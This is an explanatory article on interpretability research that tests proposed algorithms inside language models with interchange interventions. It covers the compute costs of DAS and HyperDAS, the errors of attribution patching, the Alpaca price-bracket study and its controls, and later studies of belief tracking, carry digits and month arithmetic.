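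Learning only the k directions of a subspace takes much less compute. With k at 128, the matrix for an Alpaca-sized hidden state has 1/32 as many entries. The arithmetic for keeping the directions perpendicular grows roughly as dk² instead of d³, so it is about 1,000 times smaller here. But the experimenter has to choose k again, and may need several small searches in place of one large one.

### The number of searches

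In the main Alpaca experiments, Wu and colleagues searched seven layers (0, 5, 10 and so on up to 30). They covered every token position from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, plus the position just before that digit as a control. They tested four algorithms and ran each search from three random starts. For p positions, the number of searches is

7 × p × 4 × 3 = 84p.

Testing ten positions, for example, would take 840 searches and 1,260 GPU-hours. Two weeks on 16 GPUs provide 5,376 GPU-hours, enough for about 3,600 searches, but those hours also have to cover the further experiments with new price brackets, added text and different answer words.

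Searching only some of the layers and positions already saves a lot of compute. Covering every combination of the 32 layers and 80 positions, with the same four algorithms and three starts, would take 30,720 searches, or 120 days on 16 GPUs.

Whole-state patching can narrow the grid because it involves no training. With the number of forward passes in one Boundless DAS search, it could test all 2,560 combinations of layer and position on more than 40 pairs of inputs. It can miss a location where the hidden state stores two variables, because copying both may leave the answer unchanged even when copying either one alone would change it.

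### The human work

The model must do the task well, and the task must need an intermediate step. "Say yes if it costs more than 2.50 dollars" does not qualify, because a single comparison solves it. Wu and colleagues tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several instruction-tuned models available in 2023, and mostly struggled to find tasks the models could do. They also had to restrict the width of the brackets in the price task, because Alpaca made too many errors at other widths.

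Once someone has written an algorithm as a program, the program can label any number of input pairs automatically. Thinking of the right algorithm is harder to automate, and a search can support only an algorithm that someone has proposed. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms but acknowledge that many others would solve the task.

The input pairs also need care. For their benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 unfinished sentences that name two people and then describe one of them giving something away. The model should complete each sentence with the other person's name. They used only names that are a single token in all the models they tested, and they fixed the counterpart inputs for each sentence so that everyone would run the same swaps. They also wrote about 75,000 arithmetic problems in six phrasings.

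The choice of counterpart affects what the experiment measures. If the counterpart replaces one of the names with a random name, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the correct name to a random one. Mueller and colleagues point out that this is a different task from producing the correct name.

### Learning which token to change

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search over token positions with a learned choice. The researchers trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to set up each swap in Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The hypernetwork takes in a short description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and Llama's hidden states on the base and source inputs.

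The hypernetwork gives each pairing of a base token with a source token a weight between 0 and 1. During training, the swap blends hidden states according to these weights. For evaluation, the researchers keep only the strongest one-to-one pairings. The hypernetwork also produces a vector v that adapts a shared 128-dimensional subspace to the variable:

P′ = (I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv)P.

This operation is a reflection. It preserves lengths and angles, so the directions stay perpendicular without a matrix exponential.

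Sun and colleagues compared the computation HyperDAS needs with that of a version of DAS that always intervenes on the last token of a name. When the target was a city's country, one pass through the training data took 468,923 trillion arithmetic operations with HyperDAS and 193,833 trillion with DAS, or 2.4 times as many with HyperDAS. HyperDAS therefore takes less computation per pass than running DAS at three or more positions.

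Llama itself takes 16 GB of memory. HyperDAS adds 52 GB, however many variables it covers, while DAS adds 4.1 GB for each variable. For the 23 variables in their benchmark, Sun and colleagues give totals of 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110.3 GB for DAS. The DAS total is for training all 23 subspaces at once. Training them one after another would need only about 20 GB at a time.

HyperDAS still searches one layer at a time, and its flexibility creates new ways to get the right output without locating the variable. The researchers had to hide part of the base prompt from the hypernetwork, which could otherwise infer whether the answer was supposed to change and intervene only then. They also had to penalise it for pairing one source token with many base tokens, because without the penalty it copied information from the last token of the source name into most of the base sentence.

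Even with these precautions, some of the learned locations are hard to interpret. In deep layers, HyperDAS often intervened on punctuation in structured prompts, which was not previously known to store such information. Sun and colleagues warn that powerful supervised methods like theirs can produce false positives.

### Estimating many swaps from one gradient

Searching over smaller components takes many more tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each position. Testing them all by actual swaps would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

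Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these swaps from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with value a_b on the base input and a_s on the source input, the estimated effect is

g · (a_s − a_b),

where g is the gradient of the output score with respect to that component on the base run. The estimate is exact if the score changes along a straight line. Suppose instead that the score is a², the base value is 1 and the source value is 3. The swap raises the score from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at the base value is 2, so the estimate is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, half the true effect.

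Kramár and colleagues identify saturation as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. When an attention head gives almost all its weight to one token, small changes to its inputs have almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero, even though a full swap could redirect the head to another token. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the later steps, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

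The other reason is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the second effect is estimated as −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is only 0.1. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They then check the highest-ranked components with real swaps, which removes false positives but cannot recover a component that ranked too low to be checked.

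Zhang and Wang measured the errors of attribution patching on models with up to 9 billion parameters (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026). They averaged the error over the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, and expressed it as a share of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% for two tasks and 53% for recalling facts.

They add a correction for curvature, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is a_s − a_b and H contains the second derivatives of the score. In the example with a², this adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and gives the exact answer, 8. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error to about 8% for the first two tasks but only to 50.5% for factual recall.

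On models with at least 8 billion parameters, the correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. An older alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the base and source values. Zhang and Wang estimate it would take about 25 GPU-days per task at this scale. They also propose correcting only the components whose curvature term is large relative to the original estimate. On one task with GPT-2, a small model, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

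Errors in the ranking matter if researchers use it to choose which components to study. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on a task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who studied only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Even an accurate ranking measures only how much each component affects the output. To find out which variable a component stores, researchers still need a high-level model and interchange interventions.

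### Software and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla study

Shared software saves researchers from rewriting each model's code. Wu and colleagues released their code in pyvene, an open-source library for intervening on neural networks. NNsight is another library for reading and changing a model's hidden states. Zhang and Wang used a third, TransformerLens, for all their experiments.

For *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues had to redesign their own software extensively to handle Chinchilla, which is ten times the size of Alpaca. They were looking for the components that choose the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and did not use DAS. They needed a large model because the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 26% when it had to give the letter, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter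 version scored 68%.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 5,200 components. Apart from a common scaling factor, the scores for the next token are the sum of these components' direct contributions, so one forward pass per prompt was enough to measure them all. The researchers averaged the contributions over 128 prompts and found that 45 components made up 80% of the total positive contribution, so they had to patch only those 45 individually. Copying all 45 together from another prompt recovered most of the model's accuracy on that prompt's answer.

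Lieberum and colleagues had less success working out what the components represent. Some heads attended to the letter of the correct answer, and the researchers could reduce the information guiding this attention to three dimensions without hurting performance. These dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The researchers called identifying components manually "very labor intensive" and recommended automating it as far as possible.

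## The Alpaca experiment

Wu and colleagues first described the Alpaca experiment in Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* on 9 May 2023 and published the full study at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. They knew of no earlier work that had applied causal abstraction to a large, general-purpose language model.

### The prompt and the four algorithms

The experiment uses the fixed template that Alpaca's developers released with the model. In an example from Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023), *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, the prompt opens with two sentences that introduce an instruction and an input and ask for a suitable response. The instruction is to answer yes if the cost is between 1.60 and 4.11 dollars, and no otherwise. The input is "0.32 dollars", so the correct answer is No. The prompt ends with a heading for the response. Every prompt in their code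 is 82 tokens long, so a given position always falls at the same point in the text.

Wu and colleagues drew the amounts at random from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars and kept the brackets between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide. Over more than 300 samples of 1,000 prompts each, Alpaca answered 85% correctly on average. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would get about half of them right.

They tested four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

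- **Left boundary** is the boundary algorithm, with the single variable "above the lower bound".
- **Both boundaries** adds a second variable, "below the upper bound", and outputs Yes if both are true.
- **Midpoint** is the midpoint algorithm. The researchers looked only for the midpoint itself, and not for the distance or the half-width.
- **Bracket identity** stores the two bounds together as one variable and leaves both comparisons to the output step.

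The table gives the highest IIA that each algorithm reached at any layer and position, and the algorithms' predictions for one pair of inputs. The base input has the bracket 2.00–6.00 and the amount 7.80, so the correct answer is No. The source input has the bracket 3.00–8.00 and the amount 5.00, so the correct answer is Yes.

| High-level model | Variable copied from the source | Predicted output | Highest IIA |
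|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Above the lower bound | No | 0.90 |
| Both boundaries | Above the lower bound, or below the upper bound | No, or Yes | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | Midpoint | No | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds | Yes | 0.72 |

Copying both bounds changes the bracket to 3.00–8.00, which contains 7.80. Copying only the midpoint changes it to 3.50–7.50, which does not.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against the lower and upper bounds. The two algorithms with boundary checks scored at least as high as Alpaca's task accuracy, while the midpoint and bracket identity algorithms scored well below it.

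IIA is usually no higher than task accuracy, but it was higher for the left boundary algorithm. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can sometimes put the network in a better state. For example, Alpaca might wrongly treat 3.05 as below a lower bound of 3.00. Copying a clear "true" from a source input with an amount far above its bound could correct the error.

With random rotations, the midpoint and bracket identity algorithms both scored about 0.60. With trained rotations, midpoint scored 40% of the way from that baseline to Alpaca's task accuracy, and bracket identity scored 48% of the way. A trained rotation can therefore produce part of the predicted effect even for an algorithm that the researchers reject.

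*Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial with code, reproduced the left boundary result at one location, layer 15 and position 80. After training on 8,000 pairs, the rotation reached an IIA of 0.96 on 1,000 new pairs. Task accuracy was 92%, also higher than in the original study.

### Where the variables appear

The high scores for both algorithms with boundary checks formed two regions, one in the lower layers at earlier positions and the other in the upper layers at later positions. Scores elsewhere were close to the baseline. The midpoint and bracket identity algorithms showed no such structure. Their scores were somewhat above the baseline at every position, and higher at some, such as the last token.

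Wu and colleagues interpret the two regions as successive steps. Alpaca finishes checking the bounds at around layer 10 and position 75, one or two tokens after the amount. It then copies the results to the final token, where it produces the answer. Scores drop abruptly between the two regions, at positions 76 to 79. This drop is compatible with copying because an attention head can move information from position 75 to the end of the prompt without passing through the tokens between them.

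The scores show that swapping the variable at either position can change the output, but this is only indirect evidence of copying. A direct test would swap the variable at position 75 and check whether the corresponding subspace at the final token changes too.

Wu, Du and Pimentel tested what happens when two positions hold conflicting values. Positions 75 and 80 at layer 15 had each aligned well with the variable "above the lower bound". The researchers copied "true" into one and "false" into the other, and the output tended to follow position 75. They caution that this result needs more testing.

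The result is also hard to reconcile with the tutorial's IIA of 0.96. In that experiment, only position 80 received the source value, while position 75 kept the base value. In most cases where the two disagreed, the output followed position 80. The hypothesis that Alpaca always uses the value at the earlier position cannot explain both results.

In successful searches, each variable needed 5–10% of the dimensions. That is enough for the swap to work, but Alpaca may use more. The training error in the code for Wu's tutorial includes a penalty on the width of the subspace, which pushes the search toward a narrower subspace even when the output does not improve.

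### Transfer to changed prompts

A rotation might work only on the prompts it was trained on, so Wu and colleagues tested whether their alignments still worked when the prompt changed. They also separately tested prompts that Alpaca answers correctly and prompts that it gets wrong. For each test, the last column of the table gives the correlation, across layers and positions, between IIA in that test and IIA in the main experiment.

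| Test | High-level model | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training bracket, 5.49–8.49 | Left boundary | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bracket, 2.51–5.51 | Left boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | Both boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True/False" in place of "Yes/No" | Both boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets right | Both boundaries | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
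| Only prompts Alpaca gets wrong | Both boundaries | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the bracket test, the researchers trained new rotations on prompts that all used the bracket 5.49–8.49, then froze them and switched to 2.51–5.51. An amount of 4.00 is below the lower bound of the training bracket but above that of the new one. If the subspace recorded only whether the amount exceeds 5.49, it would hold the wrong value for 4.00 in the new bracket. The IIA of 0.95 suggests that the subspace instead stores a comparison with whatever lower bound the prompt gives. However, the test covers only one new bracket, which has the same width as the training bracket.

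The irrelevant prefixes were 20 short sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." Adding a prefix also moves the whole task to later token positions, but IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

Changing the answer words to "True" and "False" also gave 0.83, but the pattern across the network changed more. IIA dropped in the top three layers at the final token, and leaving out those locations raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues infer that at those locations Alpaca combines the result of the checks with the choice of answer word. The subspaces learned there probably depend partly on the words "Yes" and "No", so their high scores in the main experiment are weaker evidence for the boundary variables.

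On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers incorrectly, IIA was still 0.71. If a swap had no effect, Alpaca would keep its wrong answer, which would match the algorithm's prediction only where the swap changes the algorithm's answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the correct answer. One could test this by checking whether the errors are concentrated at amounts close to a bound.

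All these tests use versions of the price task. They support the claim that Alpaca represents the same comparisons across small changes in wording and numbers, but they do not show that it uses the same variables for other numerical problems.

### Controls

Reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated, so Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotations with random ones and kept the learned subspace sizes. At layer 10 and position 75, IIA for the both-boundaries algorithm fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so an arbitrary subspace of the same size does not work. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was already in the network and how much came from training the rotation, because only the learned rotation was adjusted by gradient descent to produce the predicted outputs.

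The code from Wu, Du and Pimentel can be used to check two simpler explanations for the tutorial's IIA of 0.96, that the place being swapped stores the finished answer or that the swap has no effect. The code draws equal numbers of pairs with predicted outputs of Yes and No, and includes every combination of a base amount and a source amount below, inside or above their brackets. If Alpaca answered every prompt correctly, either explanation would give a score of 0.65, far below 0.96. Random rotations in the original study scored below 0.65, so Alpaca's errors or the original pairs probably differed from this idealised case.

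As a stronger control, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA-7B model with random weights. Alpaca's developers built Alpaca from the pretrained LLaMA-7B, so the control has the same architecture but is untrained. The control solved almost none of the price prompts, because a random network is unlikely to output "Yes" or "No" among thousands of possible tokens.

Searches in the random network's first layer reached IIAs from 0% to 69%, depending on the token position. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 66%. At the positions that scored near 66%, the researchers found that the swap made "Yes" or "No" more probable without distinguishing between them. They could also find a subspace that made the network favour "dog" and "give" instead. In these cases, the search had steered the network toward chosen words that it would not have produced by itself.

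IIA fell to 0% in every test of whether the alignment transferred to changed conditions, and also when the researchers applied it to a second LLaMA-7B with different random weights. They write that the transfer tests "definitively clarify the situation", and conclude that the structure they found had arisen by chance and that such accidents may be more common in very large models.

Alpaca's alignments did much better, scoring between 0.83 and 0.95 when the bracket, prefix or answer words changed. But the control is less demanding than it appears. The researchers searched only the first layer of the random network, and its best score was barely above guessing, so they had no accidental alignment with a high IIA on which to try the transfer tests. A trained network also has many directions that affect its output in similar ways across prompts. If a search relied on one of these, the result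 might transfer even though the network does not use that direction to solve the task.

Hidden states after a swap can also differ from those in ordinary runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* confirmed this with the Boundless DAS setup for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the difference was larger than the variation among ordinary hidden states. This does not by itself invalidate the original claims. Adding a term to the training objective reduced the difference without lowering accuracy on the swaps.

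### Completeness and selection

The left boundary algorithm does not specify how Alpaca handles the upper bound, yet it had a higher IIA than the algorithm that specifies both checks. If Alpaca does check both bounds, the lower-scoring algorithm describes the model more completely. IIA measures how often an algorithm's predictions hold, not how much of the computation it explains.

In the extreme case, an algorithm with no intermediate variables predicts only the answer to each prompt. There is nothing to swap, so its IIA would equal Alpaca's task accuracy, 0.85. That is almost the same as the 0.86 for both boundaries, even though such an algorithm explains nothing about the network's internal steps. Each additional variable adds predictions that can fail, and Wu and colleagues note that aligning two variables at once is a harder search problem.

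They also generated different pairs for each algorithm, so a difference between scores partly reflects how hard the pairs were. When they tested both boundaries, they copied from only one source input at a time. A fuller test would copy "above the lower bound" from one source and "below the upper bound" from another in the same run, to see whether the two subspaces together still produce the right answer.

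Each reported maximum is the highest score across all the layers and positions searched, using the best of three random starts for each combination of layer and position. Taking the best start is reasonable for testing whether a good alignment exists, but it does not show how reliably a search finds one.

Reporting the largest of a few hundred scores also raises the results slightly. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, an IIA near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.01, so this selection could add up to about 0.03. That is far too little to explain the gap between left boundary (0.90) and midpoint (0.70), but it makes the gap between left boundary and both boundaries (0.86) less certain.

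### Algorithms and places not tested

In Stanford's account of the project, the researchers say that in many real applications it is unrealistic to assume that someone knows the high-level model in advance. They suggest that a person or GPT-4 could propose algorithms and revise them as results come in.

Many approximate algorithms would also fit Alpaca's behaviour. For example, a rule that compares only the whole dollars and treats a tie as inside the bracket would wrongly accept 3.20 for the bracket 3.50–7.50. It would still answer about 90% of prompts correctly, compared with Alpaca's 85%. The exact and approximate boundary checks would also make the same predictions for most swaps, so a high IIA for the exact version is some evidence for the approximate version too.

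Newer language models do seem to use rough comparisons on a related task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could answer exactly by converting both quantities to a common unit and comparing them. It could instead weigh two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, these cues favor different answers.

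They fitted simple statistical models to the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the smaller models. When two lengths were nearly equal, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences, while the true difference in length explained only 2%. Swaps along subspaces for the cues also changed the output more effectively than swaps for the alternatives tested. Wu and colleagues did not test a weighted combination of rough cues on Alpaca, and its 15% error rate does not rule one out.

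A low IIA is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the search may have missed the variable. Their choice of positions also makes the comparison less even, because they started at the amount and used the position just before it as a control. Alpaca cannot compute "above the lower bound" any earlier, since it depends on the amount.

The midpoint and the bracket depend only on the instruction, which comes before the amount. Alpaca could compute either one while processing the instruction and store it there. It could then retrieve the value from there when processing later tokens, and a swap at a single later position would leave the stored value unchanged. The position before the amount is also not a proper control for these two variables, since Alpaca has already received both bounds by then. The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are therefore evidence against these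 variables only at the places searched. According to Stanford's page, IIA can rank proposed alignments but cannot support conclusive inferences about failed ones.

### The claim about 100% IIA

Wu and colleagues say that if an algorithm reached 100% IIA with Boundless DAS, they could claim to have identified a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. They derive this from the formal theory of Geiger and colleagues. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* interprets IIA the same way, with 100% meaning exact abstraction and a lower score giving the degree of approximate abstraction.

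None of the four algorithms could reach 100% on Alpaca over all possible pairs, because an input paired with itself produces Alpaca's ordinary answer, which is wrong about 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues note that an algorithm that also predicted Alpaca's errors could reach 100%, and they recommend modelling those errors in future work.

Experimenters can also measure IIA only on a sample of pairs. If all 1,000 test pairs succeeded, the failure rate across all similar pairs could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound would not apply to prompts of a different kind.

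The random LLaMA experiment points to a further difficulty. Under the theory, an alignment passes if matching interventions have matching effects, regardless of how the experimenter found it. Boundless DAS searches a very large space for alignments that pass. In the random network, which could not do the task, it found one that produced the right kind of output on the original prompts, but the effect disappeared when the prompts changed.

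This alignment is not a counterexample to the theory, because its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 69%, close to chance. But Wu and colleagues dismissed it as accidental because it failed to transfer. An alignment that reached 100% on one set of prompts in another network could also be accidental. That would show a match on those prompts, but researchers would still need transfer tests before concluding that the algorithm describes how the network solves the task more generally.

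## Mechanisms tested in later and larger models

Since the Alpaca study, researchers have tested proposed algorithms on larger models and on tasks other than checking a price. The table lists six tasks from 2025 and 2026, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Models | Size | Instruction-tuned | What the researchers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking beliefs in a story | Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 14–405 | Yes | Whole hidden states, and selected directions in the 70-billion model |
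| Carrying a digit in addition | Olmo 3, at two stages of training | 7 | Yes | Subspaces from Boundless DAS |
| Counting forward in months, weekdays or hours | Llama 3.1 | 8 | No | Subspaces from DAS |
| Comparing quantities with units | Qwen3, Olmo 3 | 4–32 | Two of seven | Subspaces from DAS |
| Choosing a pronoun | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 | 1–72 | Yes | Subspaces from Boundless DAS up to 13 billion, whole hidden states above that |
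| Recognising a drug by its name | OLMo 3, Qwen2.5 | 7 | Yes | Whole hidden states and subspaces from DAS |

### Tracking beliefs in a story

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models answer questions about what a character believes. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other did. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee", but when asked what Bob believes it contains, the model should answer "unknown".

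Most of the models they tried could not do this reliably. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of such questions correctly, and 92% when the story also stated who could see whom. The 8-billion-parameter model of the same generation scored 35% and 9%, respectively. The researchers ran their interventions on examples that the model answered correctly.

Their high-level model relies on the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second of their kind. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs. The algorithm uses them in two lookups, which they call lookbacks:

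1. **Binding lookback.** The hidden state at "coffee" holds copies of the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, which serve as an address. It also holds a payload, the information to retrieve, which here is the label "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their ordering IDs to the last token of the prompt. This copy is the pointer. It matches the address at "coffee", so the model retrieves "second drink".
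2. **Answer lookback.** The label "second drink" now serves as the pointer. It matches the same label at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

A question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer "first character, second object", which matches neither address. In the network, attention heads do the matching. Each head computes one vector from the current hidden state and one from each earlier hidden state, and gives an earlier token more weight when its vector matches the current one more closely. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is useful because the model processes the story before it has any information about the question.

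The researchers first tested the answer lookback. Suppose the base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token, a colon, from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. If that hidden state holds the answer, the output should become "tea". If it holds the pointer "first drink", the remaining layers should look up the first drink in the base story and output "beer", which is not the correct answer to either input.

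Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the output to "beer", and swaps after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 pairs. The lookup therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56.

To find the addresses, they used a source story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the hidden state at "beer" with the one at "beer" in the source story, where beer is the second drink, and did the same for "coffee". Copying the word alone would change nothing, since the words are identical. But Carla's pointer now matches the address at "beer", so the algorithm predicts "beer". This effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38.

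The ordering IDs should originate at the names and objects. Swapping the hidden states there while holding those at the drinks fixed changed the pointer but not the addresses, and the output changed as predicted at layers 20 to 34. When the addresses could change too, they still matched the pointer, and the answer usually stayed the same. The algorithm also predicts this, so the second test is a useful control.

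| Variable | Where the researchers copied hidden states | Layers | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of character and object | Names and objects in the story | 20–34 | coffee → beer |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | Both drinks | 33–38 | coffee → beer |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | Final colon | 34–52 | coffee → beer |
| Payload of the answer lookback | Final colon | After 56 | coffee → tea |

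All these swaps copied whole hidden states, so they required no training that could have created the effects. To narrow down the location, Prakash and colleagues also used desiderata-based masking. They computed the main directions of variation from 500 examples, then trained a mask on 80 pairs to select some of those directions. In the answer lookback tests, swapping only the selected directions worked as well as swapping whole hidden states.

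The samples are small, so even 80 successes out of 80 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7% on similar stories, at 95% confidence. With only two drinks in a story, a swap might also produce "beer" merely by making "coffee" less likely. That explanation is less plausible for stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, and the same tests supported the algorithm on such stories in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

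Some stories add that Bob can see what Carla does and so knows about the coffee. For these, Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which the model forms a label for who can see whom at the sentence that states it, and later tokens use a copy of this label to retrieve information about the observed character. Copying hidden states from a story where the character can see into one where the character cannot changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. This worked with states from the visibility sentence at layers 10 to 23, or from the question and answer tokens after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, only both swaps together worked. A lookback would produce this gap, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves them mismatched. The researchers are less certain about what information the model retrieves, and say they could not determine this from stories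 with two characters.

The whole-state tests showed the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also showed similar stages on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. The answer pointer appeared at layers 33 to 51 on BigToM, almost the same range as before, but in a substantially different subspace. The algorithm therefore seems to carry over to new stories better than the learned directions do. Researchers who want to monitor how a model represents beliefs cannot assume that directions found on one set of stories will work on another.

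### A carry digit at two stages of training

Developers usually train an instruction-tuned model in several stages. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct first went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then training on preferences between responses, then reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Its developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each stage, so researchers can test whether the later stages change how the model solves a problem. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* attempted this test for the carry in column-by-column addition.

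For example, 1234 + 1152 is 2386, with no carry from the units column into the tens. In 2418 + 3358, the units add up to 16, so 1 carries over. Copying that carry into the first problem should raise its tens digit by one and leave the other digits alone, giving 2396. The study counted a swap as successful only if the model produced the complete expected answer.

The Boundless DAS search covered four layers and two positions in the written calculation for each of two checkpoints, one taken after supervised fine-tuning and the other after all three training stages. It trained on 1,024 pairs and used another 256 to choose the best of three random starts. The learned swaps rarely gave the predicted answer on new problems, though they did so somewhat more often in the final checkpoint. In 37.5% of pairs at the earlier checkpoint, they also changed digits that should have stayed the same.

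Even if the swaps had worked, they would have done little to locate the carry, because the subspaces fill about half the hidden state. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, about half of the squared length of any given direction, so swapping it transfers much of whatever else the hidden state stores, such as the digits. In Alpaca, by comparison, 5–10% of the dimensions were enough for each variable.

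Subspaces of the same size can point in different directions, so the similar sizes are also not evidence that the two checkpoints store the carry in the same place. Some overlap would be weak evidence, since subspaces with 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions must share at least 143 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Other methods were inconclusive. Probes at the last token of the prompt predicted the incoming carry with 71% accuracy in the earlier checkpoint and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing hidden states along the probes' directions had no more effect on the answer than pushing them along random directions. Copying whole hidden states for eight tokens before the relevant column did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 pairs.

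One possible reason is that the carry is available in several places. In a separate experiment, blocking the model's attention to a written statement that used the carry disrupted the rest of the calculation little more than blocking a random statement. When the preceding statement, which usually produced the carry, was blocked as well, the final checkpoint made clearly more errors than when a random pair of statements was blocked. If the model can recover a carry from nearby text, swapping one hidden state might not be enough to change it.

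To test directly whether post-training changed the mechanism, researchers could learn a subspace on one checkpoint and apply it to the other. This test requires a subspace that works on at least one of the checkpoints. The final checkpoint's higher score could mean that it represents the carry more clearly, or only that the search for a subspace was more successful.

The study found a clearer difference in the reasoning the checkpoints write. On 100 addition problems, the earlier checkpoint answered 89% correctly when given its own written reasoning and 96% when given the final checkpoint's. The final checkpoint answered 91% correctly with the earlier checkpoint's reasoning and 95% with its own. Later training seems to have made the written steps more useful, without a detectable change in how the model uses steps it is given.

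### Sums behind months and units

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared two algorithms a model could use to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. The model could count around a cycle of twelve to reach February directly, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, which correctly answers 82% of such month questions for offsets of up to a year.

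The first DAS experiments targeted the last token and used subspaces of up to eight dimensions for months. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave an IIA of nearly 1.00. Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and IIA for the resulting month reached 1.00. The block therefore appears to combine the two inputs.

However, an IIA of 1.00 for the resulting month does not distinguish between the algorithms. If the subspace stores 14 instead of February, a swap still makes the model answer "February", because later layers convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues therefore needed a task in which 14 and February lead to different outputs.

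They found one in ordinary addition. They copied values from the hidden state for the question about August into a prompt that asks for the sum of two numbers, replacing only the values in the subspaces that DAS had found for the results of the two tasks. The model tended to output 14. Across all such swaps, it gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches, and it never output a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is September. This contradicts the first algorithm, under which the hidden state would store the same value for both.

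Swaps in the other direction also worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For example, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". When the model named the wrong month, copying from that question into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. This suggests that the model had often added correctly, and that many of the errors arise when it converts the sum to a month.

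Feucht and colleagues then traced the addition to 28 neurons in the layer-18 block, about 0.2% of the block's neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. This smaller drop came mostly from problems with two large numbers, so the set of 28 probably misses some neurons that matter for large sums. The researchers did not study how the model converts a sum to a month, and they caution that other models may work differently.

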